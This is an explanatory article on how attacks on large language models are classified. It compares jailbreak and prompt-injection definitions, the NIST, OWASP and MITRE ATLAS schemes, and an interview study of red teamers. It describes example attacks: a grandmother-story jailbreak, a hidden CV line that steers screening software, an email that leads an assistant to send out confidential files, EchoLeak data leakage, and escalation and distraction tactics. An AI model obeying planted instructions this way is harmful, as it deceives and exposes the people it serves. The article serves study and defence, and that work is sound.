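# Taxonomies of attacks on large language models and the field evidence needed to build them

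## What is an attack on a language model, and what does a taxonomy of attacks do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots, email assistants and coding agents run on LLMs. An attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model, or an application built on it, break its rules or act against its maker's intentions. Some attackers mean harm, while others attack a system only to find its weaknesses, which is called red teaming.

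Attacking a language model takes little skill, at least at first. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, point out that fooling an image classifier had required technical knowledge, while the chat interfaces of late 2022 let anyone try in ordinary language. People soon posted many screenshots of forbidden output on Twitter and Reddit. A taxonomy of attacks is an attempt to organize these tricks, and it makes little sense without some idea of what the tricks act on.

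### What a model reads

A model usually receives more than the user's question. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ in *SoK*, which presents a taxonomy called PIAtlas. The system prompt, s, contains standing instructions that the application's developer writes and the user normally does not see; u is the user's message; and d is everything else the application fetches, such as web pages, emails, files and the results of software tools. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the same input as the question.

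The model should take its instructions from s and u and treat d only as information. Vendors' documents also rank the developer above the user and give no authority to retrieved pages, uploaded files and tool results. Vendors try to train the model to follow this ranking, but nothing built into the model enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a model as resolving conflicts between instructions by learned heuristics, without hard constraints.

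The reason is that a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database a query with separate slots for data, and the database engine will never run their contents as commands, but a language model has no such slots. David C thinks the weakness may never go away completely.

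Developers have tried to add the missing boundary afterwards by training models further, marking data as data, or filtering suspicious text. In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes an October 2025 test of twelve published defenses. Persistent attackers got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

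This confusion can occur without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life as if it were a gerbil. Its builder had given it the documentation for Willison's software, including release notes that contained an example prompt about a gerbil. The search retrieved that passage, and the model followed the prompt.

### Jailbreaks, injections and data extraction

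A model's rules come from safety training or from the system prompt. In safety training, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Willison noted in March 2024 that Meta's Llama 2 resists harmful requests even without a system prompt. Other rules exist only as text in the system prompt, and he gave the restrictions on ChatGPT's image generator as an example.

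A jailbreak is an attack by the user on the model's safety training, meant to get content that the model was trained to refuse. In one well-known case, the user asks for a bedtime story, of the kind a grandmother used to tell, that contains instructions for making a weapon.

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text overrides trusted instructions. It is direct if the user types the text. Suppose a developer builds a translation app by putting an instruction to translate in front of whatever the user enters. A user who tells the app to forget the translation and write a pirate poem may well get the poem. Injection is indirect if the text reaches the model through a web page, file, email or tool result. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. The applicant never uses the software, and the attack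 deceives the recruiter, who is the software's legitimate user.

Data extraction attacks obtain information the system should not reveal, such as training data, hidden instructions or private files. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made this kind of attack possible. An email containing instructions could cause the assistant to leak private data to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything.

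EchoLeak was also an indirect prompt injection. It fits both categories because "injection" refers to a method and "data extraction" to a result, which makes the attack hard to place in a single category. According to Cisco, the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025 lists data extraction as a technique alongside direct and indirect injection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* instead classifies the leaking of hidden instructions as one of two subtypes of direct injection.

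### Where a jailbreak ends and an injection begins

Some definitions of prompt injection include jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks (fixed sets of tests run on many systems), treats a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection that differs from other injections only in its narrower aim. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the consortium's position, defines a jailbreak as a prompt by which a user tries to get around safety constraints. The NCSC's general guidance on AI security defines injection as any input that a user creates to make the model behave in an unintended way, which also covers jailbreaks.

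Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, rejects this. He named it after SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command, and he counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, blames the name for the confusion, since people who have never heard of SQL injection take it to mean putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, says he had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

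Willison worries that a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch the grandmother story but let through an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because nothing in that email looks harmful. He also thought prompt injection was more serious than jailbreaking, since its damage grows with what the application can do, while a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot. He made that judgment in March 2024, and it depends on how much harm a user could do with the content that a model refuses to give.

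He concedes that the two overlap a good deal, and Damianakis and Psounis make the overlap part of their definitions. They define jailbreaks by goal and target and injections by how the attack works, with neither category containing the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from direct injections more clearly, by whether the agent may ever do what the user wants. Getting a pricing formula out of a sales bot is injection, because revealing the formula might be fine during an internal audit. Asking for help making a bioweapon is a jailbreak, because giving that help is never fine. Formally, a jailbreak is a user objective o₀ outside the set **O** of allowed objectives.

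Here is how three of these definitions sort the same three attacks.

| Attack by a user | Maple and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting weapon instructions from a model that has no system prompt | Jailbreak, therefore also injection | Jailbreak only | Jailbreak only |
| Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor | Injection only | Injection only | Injection only |
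| Getting weapon instructions from a chatbot whose system prompt also forbids them | Jailbreak, therefore also injection | Both | Jailbreak only |

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) instead describes injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and jailbreaking then removes the safeguard that would have stopped the model from acting on them.

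The main dispute is over how to classify an attack on a model with no system prompt. Damianakis and Psounis don't count it as injection because there is no instruction to override. To call it injection, you have to count safety training as a trusted instruction. They come fairly close to doing so, since they rank the trainer's hard rules as the highest authority, but they classify violations of those rules as jailbreaking and violations of every lower tier as injection. So the two camps largely agree about how the attacks work and disagree about where in the ranking to separate jailbreaking from injection. The choice matters little for MLCommons, since its benchmark tests only jailbreaks and leaves out indirect injection.

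The choice of definition changes how many prompt injections a dataset contains. Damianakis and Psounis collected attacks from twenty public datasets, including Agent-SafetyBench, which supplied 24 templates (reusable attack texts that can carry different requests). Twenty of the 24 are jailbreaks aimed at safety training. The wide definition includes these, so all 24 templates count as injections, and they cover all six of the classes into which PIAtlas sorts attacks. The narrow definition excludes them, which leaves four injections in a single class. A company that had tested its product on this benchmark could therefore claim to have covered all six classes of prompt injection or only one, from the same tests.

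Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the twenty disputed ones make up less than half a percent of them. The narrow definition had a larger effect on which benchmarks they chose. It led them to leave out benchmarks devoted to jailbreaks altogether, and the percentages don't reflect that exclusion.

### Hazard, attack and risk

Jailbreaks and injections are both ways of attacking a model, and neither term specifies what harm the output could do. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards, attacks and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, defined by its content or outcome, such as violent crime, self-harm or a breach of privacy. An attack is the strategy someone uses to produce the hazardous output. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity.

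Hazard and attack vary independently. An attacker can use a bedtime story to ask about weapons or a stranger's home address, and can also ask about weapons in a code that hides the meaning from a filter. MLCommons uses this independence in its tests by taking a prompt that already has a hazard label, rewriting it with an attack, and keeping the label. It can then record any change in the model's behavior along with both the hazard and the attack. Its older safety benchmark, AILuminate, sorted prompts only by hazard, so users could not tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted.

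You can't judge an attack's risk from either label. An attack that nearly always works may only make the model write a pirate poem. Knowing how common an attack is in published collections doesn't help either, because, as Damianakis and Psounis warn, that reflects what the dataset makers chose to generate.

### What a taxonomy adds to a list

A list of attacks can include anything its compilers think important. OWASP, a software security organization, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. The first three in the 2026 edition, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection is an attack, disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a design fault in which an AI agent has more power than its job requires.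 EchoLeak was a prompt injection that disclosed sensitive information, so it falls under two headings. This overlap is harmless in a list of priorities, but a count of attacks by heading would include EchoLeak twice.

A taxonomy needs an axis, the single property it sorts by. PIAtlas sorts by how the attacker constructs the text, and deliberately ignores how the attacker came up with the text, how it reaches the model and what the attacker wants. Large reference works often combine several properties. The NIST (2025) taxonomy, for example, covers the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

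A taxonomy also has levels. Inie and colleagues sort the attacks they learned about into 12 strategies, or general approaches, and 35 techniques, which are concrete ways of carrying out those strategies. PIAtlas has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A category with no subdivisions is called a leaf.

A taxonomy also needs rules for placing a new case. For example, when an attacker falsely claims authority over the model, PIAtlas classifies the attack as social engineering if the claim is in ordinary prose, and as structural spoofing if it imitates the format of a system message. Two people who independently apply that rule to the same text should reach the same answer. The rules also determine whether an attack may have several labels, as PIAtlas allows, or must go into exactly one leaf, as MLCommons requires.

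The most obvious benefit of a taxonomy is a set of shared names. Vassilev and Oprea (2025) wrote NIST's taxonomy partly to establish a common language for the field, and the field needs one. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories in any of them. Some datasets only label whether a text is an attack, while others describe the technique in their makers' own terms.

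A taxonomy also lets a tester look for gaps. Informal collections fill up with famous jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a role, and Maple and colleagues warn that less visible methods then go untested. If a model does better this year than last, it may have improved, or the testers may have used a different mix of attacks. They can check the mix if the attacks are sorted into categories, but this won't show that a kind of attack is missing if the taxonomy has no category for it.

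Finally, categories supply units for counting. To say that a kind of attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, you need to know which attempts belong to that kind. If two labelers disagree about that, the percentage changes even though the model hasn't. Categories can also overlap. PIAtlas lets one template carry several labels, so the shares of its six classes in the 4,663 templates add up to about 191 percent. Each share is the fraction of templates that use a given construction, but you can't add two shares to find how many templates use either one.

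## By which properties have attacks been sorted?

Researchers have never agreed on one property to sort attacks by. Damianakis and Psounis found more than a dozen earlier taxonomies of jailbreaks and prompt injections, whose main axes range from the attacker's access to the kind of damage. An attack's category in one taxonomy is usually a poor guide to its category in another, because each taxonomy sorts by a different property.

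An email assistant might be able to read its user's mailbox, open files and send messages. An outsider could send the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant might read the instructions, follow them and send the outsider a confidential file.

### The main axes

Sorting attacks by stage shows whether the attacker intervened during pretraining, fine-tuning or deployment. The email attack happens during deployment and leaves the model unchanged, so deleting the email normally ends it. If the outsider had instead published a web page that a developer later collected as training data, the attack would be data poisoning, and deleting the page would not undo what the model had learned. The stage therefore helps to show whether the company that runs the assistant or the developer that trained the model has to repair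 the damage.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by stage and by the access they require. A jailbreak needs only the application's input box, so anyone can attempt one. Attacks on training require access to the training data or the training procedure, and Verma and colleagues expect them to come mostly from insiders or state agencies. That is probably too reassuring for models trained on web pages, because someone who publishes a page that a crawler collects alters the training data without any access to the developer's systems.

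Access is also different from knowledge. The outsider in the example has less access than an ordinary user because they have no account with the assistant, but they may know from the vendor's documentation exactly which tools it can use. Many papers merge access and knowledge into one pair of terms. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) call a model white-box if the attacker has full access to its architecture, parameters or even training data, and black-box if the attacker can only use it through the provider's interface. These terms become ambiguous when someone develops an attack on an openly available model and then uses it on a closed one, because the search was white-box but the attack was black-box. PIAtlas avoids this problem by ignoring how the attacker found the text.

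Some schemes sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An early one by Perez and Ribeiro had two categories, hijacking the model's task and leaking its prompt. Later schemes often list types of harm, such as hate speech, misinformation and loss of privacy. Verma and colleagues think such lists help policymakers see which risks a model is ready for but don't help engineers find where in development a failure arose. Other schemes sort attacks by victim, such as one cited by Lin and colleagues that separates risks to users, the model and third parties.

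Security engineers have long classified damage by whether an attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and behavior stay as they should be, and availability that the system keeps working. The email attack clearly breaches confidentiality. It arguably breaches integrity too, because the assistant did something its user never asked for. Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. A user who gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot has not read anyone's private files or stopped the service. This counts as a breach of integrity only if integrity includes the model's refusals.

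Delivery is the route by which the text reaches the model. It includes the division into direct and indirect injection, the channel (email, web page, file), the medium (text, image, sound) and the number of conversational turns. Damianakis and Psounis argue that attacks through an agent's memory, through descriptions of its tools or through other agents are familiar constructions delivered through new channels. If they are right, a taxonomy sorted by delivery needs a new entry whenever developers connect models to something new. But defenders have more control over delivery than over any other property. For example, a company can stop its assistant from acting on emails from strangers without knowing how a malicious one will be worded.

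Two further properties concern the prompt's wording. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao et al., 2024) sorts jailbreaks by the level of language the attacker manipulates: spelling, vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning or conversational context. It records the attacker's intent separately. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024) uses social science research on how people persuade each other to list 40 persuasion techniques in 13 strategies, including appeals to authority and to emotion.

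The linguistic axis applies to any text, while the persuasion axis covers only attacks that give the model some reason to comply. A request written in a code has unusual spelling but makes no argument, so the persuasion axis does not cover it. An appeal to authority in ordinary prose has normal spelling and grammar, so a linguistic scheme can place it only at the level of meaning or context, along with many attacks that have little else in common with it. Neither axis can be applied to the email example because its description does not include the outsider's words.

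### Who compiles the public schemes

Companies and regulators mostly refer to four public schemes: the NIST taxonomy, two lists from OWASP, and the ATLAS catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) drew on a literature review, conversations with specialists and their own research to write the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and took comments on a draft. The six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes. The document is voluntary guidance. NIST published the previous edition in January 2024 and restructured the part on generative AI for the 2025 edition.

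The taxonomy first separates generative AI, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. The chapters on generative AI mostly sort attacks by the attacker's route, treating supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection separately. The index sorts the same attacks by the attacker's objective, with headings for violations of availability, integrity and privacy. A fourth heading, misuse, covers jailbreaks, which have no category in the older scheme. The fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes a route rather than an objective.

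As a result, the same attack type can appear several times. Indirect prompt injection is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, and the general entry for prompt injection is listed under those three headings and misuse. The index's 20 entries for generative AI cover only 13 attack types. This repetition is convenient for a reader who wants to know which attacks could damage privacy, but adding up the entries would count prompt injection four times.

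OWASP ranks risks mainly by a vote among practitioners. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with the current list for applications built on language models, which came out in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the method, reports that the vote supplied three-quarters of each risk's weight and that the rest came from incidents, which OWASP used for the first time. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

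The vote and the incidents disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may well be true, but the count could also be low because attacks are rare or because incidents are labeled as something else. For example, a database might list an injection that leaked data as a leak. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it often involves no attacker.

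In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, which are systems that can take actions with software tools. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year to develop, with contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology companies. According to Invicti, the older list covers models that serve as a component of an application, and the newer one covers models that act, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Both lists apply to an email assistant that sends files, because it fits both descriptions.

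MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes attacks as sequences of steps. Its upper level lists tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, and its lower level lists techniques for achieving them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. Most come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders operate in computer networks. One of the newest is lateral movement, in which an attacker who controls one system uses it to reach others. MITRE notes that AI agents can be valuable targets for this because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

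MITRE maintains the catalogue with outside help. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the security company Zenity helped develop techniques against agents, and a new case study came from a user's submission. Cunningham (2026) describes a later expansion with industry partners that added techniques and countermeasures.

Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means someone has made the technique work in a research setting, and the higher labels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The label does not measure frequency, since a single incident can be enough for a technique to reach the highest level. Neither NIST's index nor OWASP's category names include a similar label.

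### Four kinds of data extraction

People use "data extraction" for at least four attacks. These differ in their targets, the access they require and the defenses needed against them, so they are a good test of how finely a scheme sorts attacks.

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text it memorized during training, such as someone's contact details. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. A company that builds on the model can filter the model's output, but only the developer can remove personal or duplicated text before training.

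In a system prompt leak, an attacker obtains a model's hidden instructions through an ordinary conversation or, as MITRE points out, from a configuration file. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover these instructions and to keep passwords and access tokens out of them. This makes a leak less damaging but does not prevent it.

Theft from the context targets private content that the application fetches for the model, such as emails, files and search results. The attacker must get text into the model's input, as in the email example, or share a system with the victim. According to SC Media, an attacker on a service with many customers may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents, even though the service checks everyone's identity. The main defense is to limit what the assistant can read and where it can send data.

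In model copying, the attacker collects a model's answers to many queries and trains another model to imitate them. The attacker wants the model's ability rather than any particular text, and may want to avoid paying for each query. Each query can be harmless on its own, so a filter may have nothing to catch. The usual defense is to limit how much each customer can use the service.

The table shows where the schemes place these attacks.

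| Attack | NIST (2025) | OWASP list for LLM applications (2026) | MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Privacy: Training Data Attacks | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage |
| Leakage of hidden instructions | Privacy: Prompt Extraction | Hidden Context Exposure | Extract LLM System Prompt, or Discover LLM System Information |
| Theft from the context | Privacy: Compromising Connected Resources, or Leaking Information from User Interactions | Sensitive Information Disclosure, or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM Data Leakage |
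| Model copying | Model Extraction, under predictive AI only | Unbounded Consumption | Extract AI Model |

NIST separates the first three most finely. Its index also lists Data Extraction and Prompt Extraction separately, so a leaked system prompt is not "data extraction" in the narrow sense of that entry. MITRE puts training data, connected data sources and other users' information into a single technique, LLM Data Leakage, so a count of it would not show whether the developer should clean its training data or the company should restrict its assistant.

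Taxonomies differ most on where they place model copying. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine now lists model cloning among the results of unbounded consumption, along with outages and ruinous bills. All three can happen when an application puts too few limits on its use, and the same limits help against all three. This grouping is sensible for designing defenses, but it makes the category useless for counting stolen models. NIST's index has no entry under generative AI for copying a chatbot.

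ATLAS has two entries for a leaked system prompt, one for its value as intellectual property and one for its use in planning further attacks. MITRE labels the first "Feasible" and the second "Demonstrated", although the attacker might type the same words in both cases. To choose between the entries, a labeler has to know why the attacker wanted the prompt, which may not be clear from a log of the conversation.

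### One email under every scheme

The email attack gets the following labels.

| Scheme or axis | Label |
|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment |
| Access | No account; can place text where the assistant will read it |
| Delivery | Indirect, by email |
| Type of damage | Confidentiality, arguably also integrity |
| NIST (2025) | Indirect Prompt Injection, under privacy; also Compromising Connected Resources |
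| OWASP list for LLM applications (2026) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) and Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02); also Excessive Agency (LLM03) if the assistant had more power than its job required |
| OWASP list for agents (2025) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) | LLM Prompt Injection, LLM Data Leakage and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Linguistic form, persuasion tactic, PIAtlas | None without the wording of the email |

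OWASP's list for agents can cover an attack's method and result with one label, while at least two are required in its list for LLM applications. OWASP (2025) gives hidden prompts that turn assistants into tools for stealing data as an example of goal hijacking, a category in the agent list. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also includes stolen data in its definition of that category.

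Small changes to the attack affect some labels but not others. If the outsider plants the same instructions in a shared document, only the delivery channel changes. If the instructions tell the assistant to delete the file instead of sending it, the attack is still an indirect injection and a goal hijack, but it no longer discloses anything, and NIST's index would class it under integrity or availability instead of privacy. If the outsider rewrites the email as a polite appeal to authority, every label above the last row stays the same. A company could block one version and miss the next, and its incident records under the NIST, OWASP and MITRE schemes would not show what had changed.

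### Why the counts cannot be added

Suppose a company records four incidents in a year:

1. The email assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider.
2. A user talks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, which contains no passwords or other secrets.
3. A chatbot shows one customer another customer's order, without anyone having attacked it.
4. A competitor copies the company's language model by querying it.

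The company wants to know how often it lost information, and it counts under the nearest heading in each scheme.

| Incident | NIST: privacy, generative AI | OWASP: Sensitive Information Disclosure | MITRE ATLAS: exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File sent to an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. System prompt revealed | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Accidental disclosure | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Model copied | No | No | Yes |
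| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to seven losses from four incidents. The totals under NIST's and OWASP's headings are the same, but only the first incident is counted under both. The NIST column omits the third incident because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, and the ATLAS column omits it because MITRE's techniques all describe an adversary's actions. OWASP includes it because a disclosure is a risk to the application whether or not someone caused it on purpose.

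Counting within one scheme can also go wrong, because a single incident can have several labels. EchoLeak has two or three in OWASP's list for LLM applications and at least three in ATLAS.

Tables that map one scheme to another help only a little. OWASP maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, so a company can find related entries. Invicti's list of the nine includes ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Even a complete mapping could not convert counts from one scheme to the other. OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure corresponds to several NIST entries, and a total of 50 disclosures doesn't show how many involved training data and how many involved files. Someone would have to relabel the incidents, which requires good descriptions. About 14 percent of the incidents OWASP collected did not have enough detail to be classified at all.

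## What did interviews with people who attack models find?

The large public schemes are based mostly on research papers, expert opinion and records of incidents. Inie and colleagues instead asked attackers what they did and why, in 28 interviews held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They published the final version of the study in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025.

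The activity had no settled name at the time. When the researchers asked participants what they called it, six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Gaming, hacking, jailbreaking and exploitation were each named by two or three participants, and at least 18 other names came up, including alchemy and spellcasting. A questionnaire about "red teaming" would have puzzled many of these people, so the researchers used grounded theory, a qualitative method that builds concepts from the data (here, the interviews) instead of testing concepts chosen beforehand. They settled on the name "LLM red teaming" only during the analysis.

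### Finding and questioning the attackers

The researchers couldn't sample attackers at random because nobody had a list of them. Instead they used purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they are likely to know, and first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking. At the end of each interview they asked who else might have something interesting to say, a method called snowball sampling. This suited a small community, as one participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active.

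The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security), an artist, students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education.

The interviews took place by video call. The researchers had a list of questions but varied their order and wording, and they explained the aims of the study only afterwards. After the first interview they began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. Skilled people often leave out automatic steps when they describe their work, and a live demonstration reveals some of them. Changing the questions partway through is normal in grounded theory, where analysis begins with the first interview and guides the later ones, though it would spoil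 a survey.

The researchers stopped after 28 interviews because they had reached saturation, the point at which new interviews add little to the categories and rarely challenge them. But saturation applies only to the kind of person a study reaches. Snowball sampling recruits participants through people they know, and these participants had been swapping prompts for weeks. Their accounts could well have begun to repeat each other even if attackers outside their circle used different methods.

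### From recordings to categories

The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per person. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers then coded the transcripts by hand in three stages. Coding means labeling passages of text and grouping the labels into categories.

In open coding, the researchers labeled whatever seemed interesting, without a fixed list of labels. Two of them coded three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees to join the coding because they valued his knowledge. The three coders divided ten more interviews among themselves, coded another two together and defined many of the labels. The first author coded the last 13 alone. They ended up attaching 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages. The labels overlapped a good deal and ranged from "strategy: distraction" to "metaphor: cooking".

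In axial coding, the researchers clustered the tags into 16 groups, such as motivation, community and approaches, plus another group for the remaining tags. They also began to work out how the groups were related, such as which explained why people attacked models and which described how. In selective coding, they went back to the interviews and decided what belonged in the final theory. Red teaming is at the center of that theory, with motives and goals as its causes and the community and its habits as its context. The theory also covers strategies and consequences.

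The researchers built the taxonomy of attacks from the 190 passages tagged "strategy" and the 134 tagged "tool". They noted similarities and differences between the passages, drew up a list of names and sorted it into concrete techniques and broader strategies. Then they reread the passages to check that the descriptions matched what participants had meant. Most of the techniques have the participants' own names, but the researchers named the strategies.

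One of the strategies is persuasion and manipulation. Several participants described distracting a model. One used an unrelated task to get a request past the filter, and another said that changing the context changed the model's priorities. A third participant started with an ordinary question about making more paper clips and asked for a little more each time, until the model described turning the world into paper clips. The same person had some success telling the model that the request served a good cause. From these accounts, the researchers derived techniques called distraction, escalating and reverse psychology. They grouped the three because each resembles something a person might do to persuade someone else.

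That last step was the researchers' interpretation, and other analysts could have grouped the passages differently. For example, the researchers list the grandmother's bedtime story as distraction. The story also gives the model a role to play, so it would fit just as well under roleplaying, and the article has no rule for choosing between them. The article also doesn't report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent labelers give the same item the same category. Agreement couldn't be measured for 23 of the 28 interviews, because only one person coded each of them. This is acceptable in grounded theory, which treats coding as interpretation, but it makes the taxonomy more useful for understanding attacks than for counting them.

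### Five families of strategies

The taxonomy's 12 strategies and 35 techniques fall into five families.

| Family | What the attacker works on | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The form in which the request is written | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | 15 |
| Rhetoric | The argument or question put to the model | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 |
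| Possible worlds | The rules of the world in which the request is set | Emulations; world building | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | The genre, story or role | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | 7 |
| Stratagems | The procedure, using knowledge of how models work | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 |

Prompt injection has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier definitions. The researchers place it in the language family because they consider the use of trusted input from the system's backend one of its defining features, and they say it typically requires very specific wording. In re-storying, the attacker continues a narrative that the developer began, but in a direction the developer did not intend. Many security researchers would also call this prompt injection because it can override the developer's instructions, but this taxonomy places it in a different family.

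In Socratic questioning, the attacker asks neutral, rather naive questions that refer indirectly to a group of people, to see whether the model will supply a stereotype without being asked for one. One participant planned these questions in a grid, with social groups along one side and ways of attacking along the other, to find out where the model failed most. A filter that examined the questions one at a time would probably not flag them.

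The possible worlds and fictionalizing families are similar. An attacker who uses a possible world describes a place with different ethics or physics, such as an imaginary computer on which everything works. Fictionalizing relies on genres and characters from the model's training data. A request that places a familiar character in an invented world could go in either family.

Stratagems concern procedure more than wording. An attacker using the scattershot strategy asks for another answer to the same prompt, starts a new conversation or makes the model's output more random. In meta-prompting, the attacker asks the model for help with the attack.

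One of the 35 techniques is a duplicate, because markers that signal the end of a text appear under both code and prompt injection. Some of the others are hardly attacks. Formal language and well-chosen examples also improve ordinary answers, and the participant who recommended writing like a professor setting an assignment was trying to get correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the line between intended and adversarial use is often unclear. Even so, 0din, a program that pays people to report weaknesses in AI models, has adopted the taxonomy.

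### What the attackers thought they were doing

The researchers define red teaming by five characteristics: it is limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual, a team effort, and dependent on what they call an alchemist mindset.

Attacking models is limit-seeking because attackers try to make a model do things its makers did not want. The researchers base this partly on participants' metaphors, which most often described the model as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object they could push around. It is a team effort because attackers borrow and adapt each other's prompts, even if they have never formally joined a team. The alchemist mindset means trying things without knowing why they work. One participant rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people usually know what a tool does, and preferred to speak of a pile of powders and potions.

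Most participants attacked models in their own time. Their main motives were curiosity, fun and concern about harm. One described becoming absorbed for an hour or two in an experiment they had never really meant to try. Another wanted to show people that a clever opponent could quickly defeat OpenAI's safeguards. Some participants attacked models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many mentioned the attention they received on social media.

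Some interviewees played games where the goal was to get a model to say something forbidden or absurd, and some wanted material for posts or art. Others looked for risks, which the researchers sort into security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness.

Several participants doubted that offensive language, which received most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. The researchers drew two distinctions that they had not found in earlier lists of harms and that a hazard label such as "hate speech" does not capture. The first is whether the user is trying to produce something harmful. A person who spends twenty turns goading a model into an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. But if the model reveals sensitive information after twenty turns, the risk remains serious because nobody can predict when it will happen again. The second distinction is between the person who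 writes the prompt and the person exposed to the result. A rude answer in a private chat affects only the user, but a user can also trick a social media bot into insulting strangers.

The community shared its discoveries on Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Professionals also depended on the community. One said they applied an academic framework to the first systems their team attacked, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

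One participant scored models in a spreadsheet, but most had no system for saving their prompts or the models' answers, and many felt they should have one. As a result, most of the community's knowledge existed as screenshots scattered around the internet. People rarely post screenshots of failures, so anyone who later collects them will see far more successful attacks than unsuccessful ones.

### What a saved prompt leaves out

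Some strategies cannot be seen in the text of a prompt. If an attacker regenerates an answer forty times and posts the best one, someone collecting prompts sees only one prompt and one answer. One participant had seen people get toxic output 12 times in 100 attempts and conclude that the model was "12% toxic". All three techniques in the scattershot strategy concern how the attacker runs the prompt, so a taxonomy built only from collected prompts could hardly have included it.

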